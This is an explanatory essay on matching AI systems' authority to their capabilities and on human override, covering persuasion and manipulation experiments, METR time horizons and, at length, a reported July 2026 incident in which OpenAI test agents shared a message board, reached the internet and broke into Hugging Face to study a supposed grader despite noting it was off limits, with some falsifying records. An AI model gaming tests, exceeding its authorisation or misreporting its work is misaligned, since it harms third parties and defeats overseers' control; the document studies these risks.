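# Tying the Authority of AI Systems to Their Capabilities, and Enforcing Human Override

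## Capability, authority and the power to take authority back

An AI system's capability is what it is able to do, and its authority is what it may do without a person's approval. The two often differ. For example, a program that can write and send a purchase order may have permission only to draft one. As AI systems have taken on longer and more consequential work, researchers, companies and legislators have come to argue over two linked questions: whether a system's authority should be narrowed as it becomes more persuasive and better at planning over long periods, and how people could reliably overrule, withdraw or switch off a powerful system already in use.

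### How a model becomes an agent, and where people can step in

Most of the systems in dispute start as a general-purpose model, a neural network whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers called weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, developers first pre-train the network on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, while an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, partly by rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify. Nobody writes the model's behaviour as rules, and researchers still understand the inner workings of these models poorly, so people have to judge a model largely by what it does.

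A model does nothing until a computer runs it, and one set of weights can run as thousands of copies at once. A hosted model runs on machines that its developer or a cloud provider controls, and users reach it over a network. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it themselves. Engineers turn either kind into an agent by adding software that connects the model to tools such as a web browser, a memory or a company's ordering system. The model proposes a step, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next step.

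Suppose a hospital uses such an agent to manage its purchasing. The developer is the company that trained the model and hosts it. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the model. The agent checks stock levels, compares suppliers, negotiates with them by email and places orders. People can intervene at four points.

| Where | At the hospital | Who can do it | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
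| One action | A pharmacist cancels an order for 4,000 vials | Hospital staff | The agent and all its other orders |
| One account | The hospital revokes the agent's login, or the developer cuts off the hospital | Hospital or developer | The same model at every other customer |
| One model | The developer withdraws the model from all its customers | Developer | Other models, and any copies the developer runs for itself |
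| All running copies | Every machine running the model stops | Whoever controls all those machines | No copy of that model |

Cancelling the vials is an override, a human decision that replaces or stops a particular action of a running system. A recall withdraws the model, temporarily or permanently, from the people who already use it. A shutdown stops every running copy.

*Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for how developers should respond to incidents, lists ways to restrict a hosted model without removing it: block particular users, cap the number of requests, shorten the model's working memory, take away its tools, or ban it from high-stakes uses. A developer can also limit access to a short list of customers, such as emergency services. The most drastic options are to pull the model from the market, power off the relevant part of the data centre, or destroy the system.

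According to the same paper, companies hesitate to shut a model down because customers come to depend on it and, in some industries, a sudden shutdown could itself cause deaths. If the hospital has let its purchasing staff go, a recall would leave it with nobody who knows how to reorder saline. With an open-weight model, the hospital could still revoke its own agent's login, but the developer could not recall copies that other people had downloaded. The extreme case is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a system (European Union law has its own definition).

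### Ability does not settle permission

Human organisations often separate ability from permission. A junior buyer may be able to sign a large contract but still need a manager's signature. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to AI agents at the oil company ExxonMobil, where they work. They rate each agent on five levels of capability and five levels of allowed autonomy. The autonomy scale runs from "hands on", where a person calls the agent for each task, to "mind off", where people set policy and the agent operates within it. An agent's capability determines the highest feasible level of autonomy. The company then chooses that level or a lower one based on how much damage an error could do, whether anyone could undo it, and who would answer for it.

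Two of the company's agents operate one level below their ceiling. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It could do the whole job unsupervised, but a bad repair can corrupt data downstream, so a person approves the consequential steps. The other helps engineers work through about 20,000 field reports a year and may only advise, because nobody can undo a wrong equipment choice once the equipment is down a well. These examples illustrate the scheme more than they test it, since Zheng and colleagues leave evaluation to future work. They do show that an organisation can deliberately give an agent less authority than its ability would allow and still find it worth using.

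Permission also has more than one dimension. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy by the user's role, which ranges from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. They treat it as a design decision separate from capability. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds another dimension, what the system can perceive and affect. The hospital could require its agent to ask before every order but let it read patient records, or it could let the agent order without asking, but only from a fixed list of gloves and syringes. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), however, most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which measure how well an agent performs rather than how much it leaves to the user.

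### The case for tightening

The argument that authority should tighten as certain abilities grow has four steps.

1. Oversight works only if the overseers can judge what a system is doing and can stop it.
2. Persuasiveness, meaning how far a system changes people's beliefs or actions measured against a comparison group, can corrupt the overseers' judgement.
3. Long-horizon planning, meaning choosing and carrying out many dependent steps toward a goal over hours, days or longer, can put harm beyond the reach of step-by-step checks.
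4. So a system's authority should depend on how well people can still check it, and should tighten where persuasion or planning has outgrown the checks.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, defends the opening premise by comparing six existing arrangements for governing AI. At one end is COMPAS, a statistical tool that estimates for American courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It predicts barely better than untrained volunteers, and its workings are a trade secret, so forced disclosure would let reviewers assess it. At the other end are the most advanced models, some of which detect that they are under evaluation and adjust their behaviour. Disclosing the weights and training logs does not prevent this. Rost admits that the most capable systems are also governed by the weakest institutions, mostly voluntary company promises, so the six cases cannot be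 used to separate the effects of a capability gap from those of bad institutional design.

Rost also finds that the power to correct or halt a system holds up better than the ability to follow its reasoning. This matters because the premise treats judging a system and stopping it as a single ability. A hospital manager who cannot tell a good supply contract from a bad one can still revoke the agent's login, but will have trouble knowing when to do so.

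Overseers can also lose their judgement through the work itself. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who click through so many permission requests that they stop reading them, and who accept a system's suggestions even when these are wrong. Long reliance on automation also erodes the skill a reviewer needs to notice errors. Part of the evidence comes from older kinds of automation and from users' own reports, and the paper calls for more studies of agents in use. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for the user to assess, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. Their remedies are mostly changes to the reviewer's job, such as enforced breaks, rotation, and planted errors to see whether anyone catches them,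 so one can accept their diagnosis without wanting limits tied to capability.

A persuasive system can weaken human review because the system under review often supplies the explanation that the reviewer reads. If the purchasing agent writes the memo recommending a single supplier, a more persuasive agent gets more of its memos approved, good and bad, even if nobody built it to manipulate. Mitchell and colleagues point out that when developers treat a user's approval as a sign of success, training can favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The danger is greatest where the user knows less than the model. *LLM Wardens* (2026) starts from that imbalance and tests a countermeasure, a second model that oversees the user's conversation with a model pursuing a hidden goal.

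The planning premise depends on how steps add up. DeBardeleben (2026) observes in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that an agent's reach can grow gradually while people see less of its work, even though each step looks reasonable on its own. The purchasing agent might move some orders to a cheaper supplier, let two rival contracts lapse, then ask for a higher spending limit to earn a volume discount. A reviewer could sensibly approve each step and find a year later that the hospital depends on one company. DeBardeleben proposes auditing the whole sequence with something other than the component that produced it.

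Even if the first three steps hold, the fourth also assumes that the harm from unchecked authority outweighs the benefits people give up by withholding it. Opponents challenge this assumption most strongly.

### The case for delegating more

Their simplest argument is that competence is the usual reason to delegate. If driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, keeping people at the wheel leads to more deaths. If the hospital's agent lets fewer drugs run out than the staff did, a ward may go short while the agent waits for each approval. Where the choice is between the agent's answer and the reviewer's, overriding improves results only if the reviewer is right more often than the agent in the cases where they disagree. That condition gets harder to meet as systems improve, so a rule that adds human vetoes as ability grows could add them where they do the most harm.

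Others doubt that AI calls for special limits at all. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, without drastic policy or technical breakthroughs. They warn that drastic measures against a feared superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies. Models have advanced a great deal since then, but that alone does not refute their argument, which rests on how slowly organisations put new abilities to use. Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose handing control to AI, and they expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling it. They therefore reject the argument for tightening limits for nearly the opposite reason to people who want machines to decide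 more.

Another objection is that risk depends more on use than on ability. DeBardeleben, whose work supports the planning premise, also writes that control should follow "the assessed risk, not simply the capability of the model". A weak model with direct access to critical machinery may be more dangerous than a strong one that can only submit proposals. Zheng and colleagues likewise allow a less capable agent more freedom within a narrow task.

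This objection weakens the fourth step less than it first seems to, because "how well people can still check it" already depends partly on the use. The real disagreement is about abilities that carry over from one use to another. An agent installed to order gloves also writes emails to managers, and if it is unusually persuasive, it is persuasive there too. Rules based on use can miss that, but basing them on capability will burden a great many harmless glove orders.

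### The November 2026 dispute

In late November 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies had a version of this argument in public. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios on 25 November that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had come to believe that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, those far beyond human intelligence, and in many cases should. Mills relied on unnamed sources for the employees' views, but also quoted the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February Amodei had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people make worse decisions.

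Rivals objected without naming Anthropic. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," wrote Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had already named the supposed attitude in *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay marked as his own opinion. In the lecture behind the essay, Ball said that people in the industry hold this view because they think it is inevitable, not because they agree it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

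Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had argued for human control in many public remarks, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei answered the same day. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, and wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". Axios stood by its story. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that the reply did not address Amodei's earlier remarks.

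In the reply, Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern and letting it do a task. Handing governance to AI is "a terrible idea", Amodei wrote, as quoted in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei had mixed views on letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software end to end. Giving AI more freedom in such tasks is often desirable and "will save a lot of lives", according to the post, as quoted in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). But Amodei would consider limits on letting AI build its successors too autonomously, and thought some deployments might have to slow or stop while workers adjust. Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, agreed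 with Amodei about the slogans.

Earlier that month, Altman had used the same words, "terrible idea", about a gradual handover of society's future, and Castro suggests that the executives may differ less in practice than their rhetoric implies. That seems right about government, but it leaves open where a task ends and governing begins, and life-critical decisions are close to that line. Buying drugs for a hospital is a task, but deciding which wards go without during a shortage looks much more like governing, and one purchasing agent could easily end up doing both.

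Much of this depends on facts that can be checked. Experiments published in 2026 bear on the premise about persuasion, and the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, bears on the premise about long-horizon planning. The claim that authority should follow people's ability to check a system already has rough counterparts in developers' capability thresholds, European law and staged permits for driverless cars. Whether people can stop a system is partly a formal question about what reason a machine could have to accept shutdown. It is also a practical question, which came up when Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, when users resisted OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o, and when American legislators proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. The practical question is hardest for a model that its developer no longer controls.

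## What the 2026 experiments show about AI persuasion

A rule that narrows a system's authority as it becomes more persuasive requires a way to measure persuasiveness. Researchers usually measure it with an experiment. They ask people for their view on a question, have one group talk to a chatbot that argues for a position and another to a chatbot about something neutral, then ask again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups. Four teams have now run versions of this experiment on almost 100,000 people in total. Their results are strong evidence that chatbots can change minds, but much weaker evidence that a persuasive system could get its supervisors to accept bad decisions.

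### One open conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI models and human experts. 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the political experiments, each conversation was about one of ten British policy proposals, and the partner was either a leading AI model (a version of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini) or a human persuader. Participants were not told which. The comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

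The human persuaders included 56 debaters of world-championship standard, who chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised on real participants and competed for £1,000 bonuses. The AI models were still more persuasive. On a 100-point scale of agreement, a conversation with an AI moved people about 14 points further than the neutral chat did, and about 6 points further than a conversation with a debater.

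The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at key moments. The debaters remained about 4 points behind. They matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human speed and length, so that it sent about 55 words after a minute and a half instead of almost 300 words within a second. With these limits, the number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

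Much of the advantage seems to come from volume, which suggests a limit that does not depend on how capable a model is. For example, a hospital could cap the length of the memos its AI purchasing agent writes. However, the experiment did not involve professional reviewers, and it changed speed and length together, so it cannot show which of them mattered.

In the last experiment, eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade participants to donate to the charity. Each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence, more than three times as much.

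Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's fundraising had no detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, with at most £1 at stake. A colleague they already trusted might have persuaded them more than the debaters did.

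### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could persuade people during ordinary use, since few people choose to spend a quarter of an hour arguing about politics with one. They built their own chatbot, with web search and other features of commercial chatbots, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in a conversation. The other two groups kept the ordinary chatbot. At the end of the eight weeks, one of these two groups had a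 single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

The covert campaign moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point in the direction the chatbot argued. The 95% confidence interval ran from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on that question could be zero, although a finer scale built from three questions showed a barely detectable shift. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points.

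The covert chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw the argument, even after the researchers added economic news stories and suggested topics to create more opportunities. Among people who did see it, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of the open conversation's. Brief mentions persuade less, and the sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in an open one. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased, and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

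The comparison is a little unfair to covert persuasion, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while a covert argument might be weeks old by the final survey. As a rough check, they looked at people who had an opening for the topic within a day of that survey. Among them, the covert effect was about three times its overall size, but still less than a third of the open conversation's effect.

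Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with open conversations probably overstate the danger to democracies. That seems right if a company quietly edits its chatbot's instructions. The conclusion is less certain if the company trains a model to persuade or accepts that some users will notice, because this experiment used deliberately restrained instructions. It also lasted twelve weeks, which is short compared with how long some people were attached to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

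### From percentage points to people

The figures of 14 and 21 points for an open conversation are in different units. Hackenburg and colleagues report the average movement along a scale of agreement, while the 21 points are a change in the share of people who would vote a certain way. On the American study's scale of agreement, the same conversation moved people by about half a step out of four, or 12% of the scale, which is close to the British result. This chatbot would therefore exceed a legal limit of 15 points if the limit applied to vote share, but not if it applied to average agreement.

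Suppose 10 million of a chatbot's users oppose a basic income and will all vote in a referendum on it, and the chatbot's owner wants them to vote yes. At an effect of 1 percentage point, eight weeks of covert argument would add 10,000,000 × 0.01 = 100,000 yes votes. Given the margin of error, the result could be anything from a loss of 160,000 yes votes to a gain of 370,000. The estimate already accounts for users who never encounter the argument.

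The 21 points apply only to people who have the open conversation. If 5% of users have it, open persuasion would gain 500,000 × 0.21 = 105,000 votes, which would match eight weeks of covert persuasion aimed at all users.

Both estimates assume that people vote the way they answer surveys, that nobody argues the other way, and that these users react as the study's participants did on average. (The open conversation moved opponents of a basic income less than supporters.) They also assume the effect lasts until polling day. If it faded as the British participants' attitudes did, the 105,000 votes would shrink to about 15,000 within five to ten months.

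The estimate of one user in twenty may be too high, since only about 0.7% of conversations on the American study's platform concerned the 2026 midterm elections. That is a share of conversations, not people, so it can't directly replace the 5%, but it suggests that an owner who waited for users to bring up politics would have few chances to persuade them.

### Why a score for the bare model can mislead

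*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) gives good reasons to doubt that a regulator could establish how persuasive a new model is by testing it once. The researchers had 76,977 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 models, and varied the models' size, training and instructions.

Larger models persuaded better, with a tenfold increase in pre-training compute associated with an extra 1.6 points of attitude change. But two releases of GPT-4o, which the researchers believed to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had post-trained them differently. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than 1 point.

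The most awkward result for a regulator came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. At each turn the researchers had it draft at least 12 replies, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations to predict changes of mind, picked the draft most likely to persuade. This raised the effect from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger version of GPT-4o. Llama's weights did not change, so a test of Llama alone would have shown only the 6-point effect.

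A useful score would therefore have to cover the whole product, including its instructions and any software that selects or edits replies, and testers would have to retest it when any of these changed. That is feasible for a hosted model, because its developer controls the product or can at least set terms for customers. It is much harder for an open-weight model, since anyone can combine it with software that selects replies after the official test is done.

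More persuasive set-ups also tended to be less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall, using an AI fact-checker they had validated against professionals. For the March 2025 release of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when the researchers told it to concentrate on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have made the model more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make facts up, it made more false claims but persuaded no better. More likely, accuracy fell because a model pushed to produce more claims runs short of true ones.

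In the 2026 experiments, whether participants felt that a persuader had lied had almost no relation to the share of that persuader's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). If that carries over to professional reviewers, a hospital manager's sense that a memo is honest is poor protection against false claims, and someone has to check them.

### Honest persuasion and manipulation

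All of these scores mix good influence with bad. A purchasing agent that convinces a manager with sound figures is doing its job, and a rule triggered by total persuasiveness would penalise it for explaining itself well. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) separate the two by method, distinguishing rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons a person can examine, from manipulation, which gets around a person's ability to reason by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information.

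The Google DeepMind team tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement. Some discussed it with a model that had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to a model that had the same kind of hidden goal but was told not to deceive. The comparison group read cards that also argued for one side, so the experiment measures the AI's effect relative to one-sided reading.

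In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate contained at least one of eight tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, compared with 8.8% from the model that had only the hidden goal. Akbulut and colleagues call this frequency propensity and measure it separately from efficacy, which is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour. The table gives one measure of efficacy, the share of people who began on the opposite side and switched, calculated from the paper's counts.

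| Subject | One-sided cards | AI with a hidden goal only | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On policy and investments, the difference in how many people switched between the model told to manipulate and the model given only a hidden goal was small and within chance. The instruction mattered more for supplements, where the model with only a hidden goal did no better than the cards. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of belief. The number of manipulative tactics a model uses is therefore a poor guide to how often it will succeed, and success on investments does little to predict success on health. Results in India also differed from those in Britain and the United States on most measures.

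Even the tactic counts are uncertain, because they rely on an AI judge. The judge matched experts' labels on 95% of clear examples, but matched human labels on only 57% of borderline ones. King (2026) cautions in DeepMind's own summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it, though the company also uses these tests as the basis for checking its models against an exploratory manipulation threshold.

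*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six leading models in six settings, from negotiations to office-style workflows, and ranked them in each by how often they manipulated. The average correlation between the rankings in different settings was 0.055, so a model's rank in one setting was almost no help in predicting its rank in another.

A model's general ability is also an unreliable guide to how manipulative it is. In *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark scored by an AI judge, four of the five models with the highest general ratings also had the highest manipulation scores. The exception was GPT-5.4, which had the second-highest general rating, so a rule that assumed manipulation rises with overall capability would have misjudged it.

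### Influence over the people who supervise a system

The argument for tightening authority is mainly about a few people, such as the manager who approves an agent's contracts or the auditor who decides whether a model is safe to release. The large experiments tested members of the public on political opinions, small donations and consumer choices. Their results do not transfer easily to managers and auditors, who could be easier or harder to persuade depending on which differences matter most.

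The covert chatbot studied by Velez and colleagues rarely got to present its argument, and when it did, a passing mention did little to change people's minds. That result is less reassuring for an agent's reviewer, who has to read the agent's reports, because the agent can argue at length in them. On the other hand, a reviewer may know the subject, consult other records, take a day to decide and expect the agent's account to be slanted. The debaters' defeat does not show that an agent would persuade such a reviewer.

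The closest experiment is probably *LLM Wardens*, in which 120 lay people each made four decisions, such as how much access to give a coding agent to their files. A model with a hidden goal achieved it 65% of the time, and 30% of the time when a second model warned the user. A talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, describes games in which 16,000 people had an incentive not to share information with an AI. The speaker called the systems' ability to extract secrets superhuman. Those players at least had a reason to be on guard, as a reviewer would, but they were keeping a secret rather than judging a proposal.

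Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026) describes a study of 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. When the consultants challenged the model's business analysis, it argued harder instead of reconsidering. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the model gave them large amounts of data and analysis they had not requested, which fits the link between volume and persuasion in the political experiments. Hila Lifshitz, one of the study's authors, told MIT Sloan that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised."

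That goes further than the evidence. The finding is about how the model replied, and a model can argue insistently without leading its reviewer to approve worse work. Stephen Downes, who writes about educational technology, also points out that the model was OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023, and doubts that the business problem had a correct answer. If it had none, a consultant who was persuaded by the model was not necessarily making a mistake.

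A direct test would need proposals whose quality the experimenters already know. They could give experienced reviewers a mix of sound and unsound contracts from a purchasing agent, let half of the reviewers read the agent's argument for each one, and count how many unsound contracts each group approves and how many sound ones it rejects. If the agent's explanations helped reviewers tell the two apart, it would have earned some authority, however persuasive it was. If they mainly led reviewers to approve more unsound contracts, the hospital would have a reason to narrow what the agent may do, or to stop letting it write the memos.

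## Long-running agents and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

The case for tightening authority rests on long-horizon planning as well as persuasion, and planning needs its own measure. The best-known candidate is the time horizon, developed by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do. The time horizon rates an agent by the length of the tasks it can finish, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and this incident can be used to check what a limit based on task length would have done in a real case.

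### How METR measures task length

Most of the tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to do them as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Agents usually do well on short tasks and badly on long ones, so METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length:

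P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, and β sets how quickly the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the curve reaches 80%.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has a 50% horizon of about 137 minutes. Suppose, for illustration, that its β is 0.6. On a task twice as long as that horizon, its chance of success would be 1 / (1 + e^0.6), or about 35%. Its chance reaches 80% when β(log₂ h − log₂ t) equals ln 4, or about 1.386, so its 80% horizon would be 137 / 2^(1.386/0.6), or about 28 minutes. A hospital would want an agent that orders its drugs to succeed far more than 80% of the time, but METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks.

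The test cannot reliably measure the newest models. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and by August it had listed no newer model. The results also depend on the statistical modelling. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

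A law that imposed stricter rules once a model's time horizon reached 40 hours, a working week, would be hard to apply because METR's present tasks could not reliably show when a model had crossed that threshold. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* calls for new tasks that take between 16 hours and five days. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the long-run doubling time at 196 days, so a series of models at 16 hours would reach 40 hours in about eight and a half months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the same data, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would take less than five months.

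In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed without help 46% of the real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, compared with 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models.

A success rate near 50% suggests a time horizon of a few hours on this work, well short of 16 hours. The comparison is rough because the two measures use different tasks and scoring, and researchers choose which tasks to delegate. Still, the gap is consistent with METR's warning that its tasks are much tidier than most paid work.

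### Finishing long tasks and planning strategically

A time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can run unattended, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's tasks also come with a fixed goal, full instructions and automatic scoring. An agent can do two days of human debugging work without having to decide what is worth doing, guess how a rival will respond or win anyone's cooperation.

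For example, the hospital's purchasing agent would need a long time horizon to reconcile a year of invoices. To manoeuvre the hospital into depending on one supplier, it would also need to predict which managers would object and time its requests around them.

The online essay *Not all capabilities will be created equal* argues that strategic ability is the threshold that matters most for humanity's survival. It defines a "strategically superhuman" agent as one better than the best groups of people at strategic action in the real world. Strategic action includes predicting people and organisations, persuading them, building coalitions, and gathering resources through plans that run for years. Such an agent could be bad at many other things, because it could pay or persuade people to do them.

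According to the essay, agents will not threaten humanity's existence before they are roughly as good as humans at strategy, but may do so soon afterwards. By then, either their goals must be compatible with human interests or people must be able to limit what they can do. The proposal puts persuasion and planning under a single threshold, which makes sense if each is more dangerous when combined with the other.

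One commenter objected that people with AI tools will get better at strategy too, so the bar will keep moving. The essay's author agreed, but expected AI systems to benefit from many of the same aids. Another commenter objected that the existence of a clever agent on a laptop, with little money, would not mean that humanity had lost. The author replied that strategic ability, as the essay defines it, depends on the agent's situation, including its resources.

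That reply answers the objection but makes the threshold hard to use in a rule. If money and access are part of the ability, a regulator cannot measure the ability before deciding what money and access the agent will have. The author also concedes that the idea is as vague as "artificial general intelligence" and offers no test for it.

### What OpenAI's agents did

Two detailed accounts of the July incident appeared on 26 August: a technical report by OpenAI, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). The three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, which also works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI and read agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and the quality of its safeguards was outside their remit.

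The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each had to attack a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. To find out the most its models could do, OpenAI turned off safeguards that normally block hacking and gave some agents enough budget to run for days. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack used an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

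Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass, and some found that they could leave each other messages on an internal service they shared. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

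About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In under 13 hours, they progressed from running commands on one of its machines to having high-level control across several groups of machines. They also copied private code and data.

The agents' apparent motive was to pass the test. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and they assumed in their reasoning that an automated grader would check their records and fail any agent that had cheated. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It labeled 97 of them as interested in the grader, though the researchers had no time to check the labels closely. OpenAI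 was not using such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was off limits. "The user only authorizes target server," one wrote, adding that this excluded Hugging Face. One agent refused to take part. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in.

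The agents also worked as a group. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and recruiters pressed others to give up their own chance of passing so that the group could learn from an experiment. A few agents with long budgets took over the notes of agents whose runs were ending. This coordination surprised the investigators, one of whom writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* of having assumed that reports of agents "leaving notes" for each other might be garbled.

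The agents did capable technical work but followed a poor strategy. They spent days trying to get round a check that did not exist, and many joined the attack without a clear account of how it would help them. The essay on strategic ability is about threats to humanity's survival, so the incident does not refute it. But a rule that applied only to AI systems with superhuman strategic ability would not have protected Hugging Face.

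There is some doubt about the details. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. They caught the model making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. At least 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that the agents had falsified, although all the cases the investigators found were small tests.

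### Who noticed, and how it stopped

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did, using its own AI-assisted monitoring, and locked the agents out on 13 July. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, that it did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

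| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to agents using a message board during ExploitGym; the on-call team advises that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of the shared service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
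| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and start new message boards |
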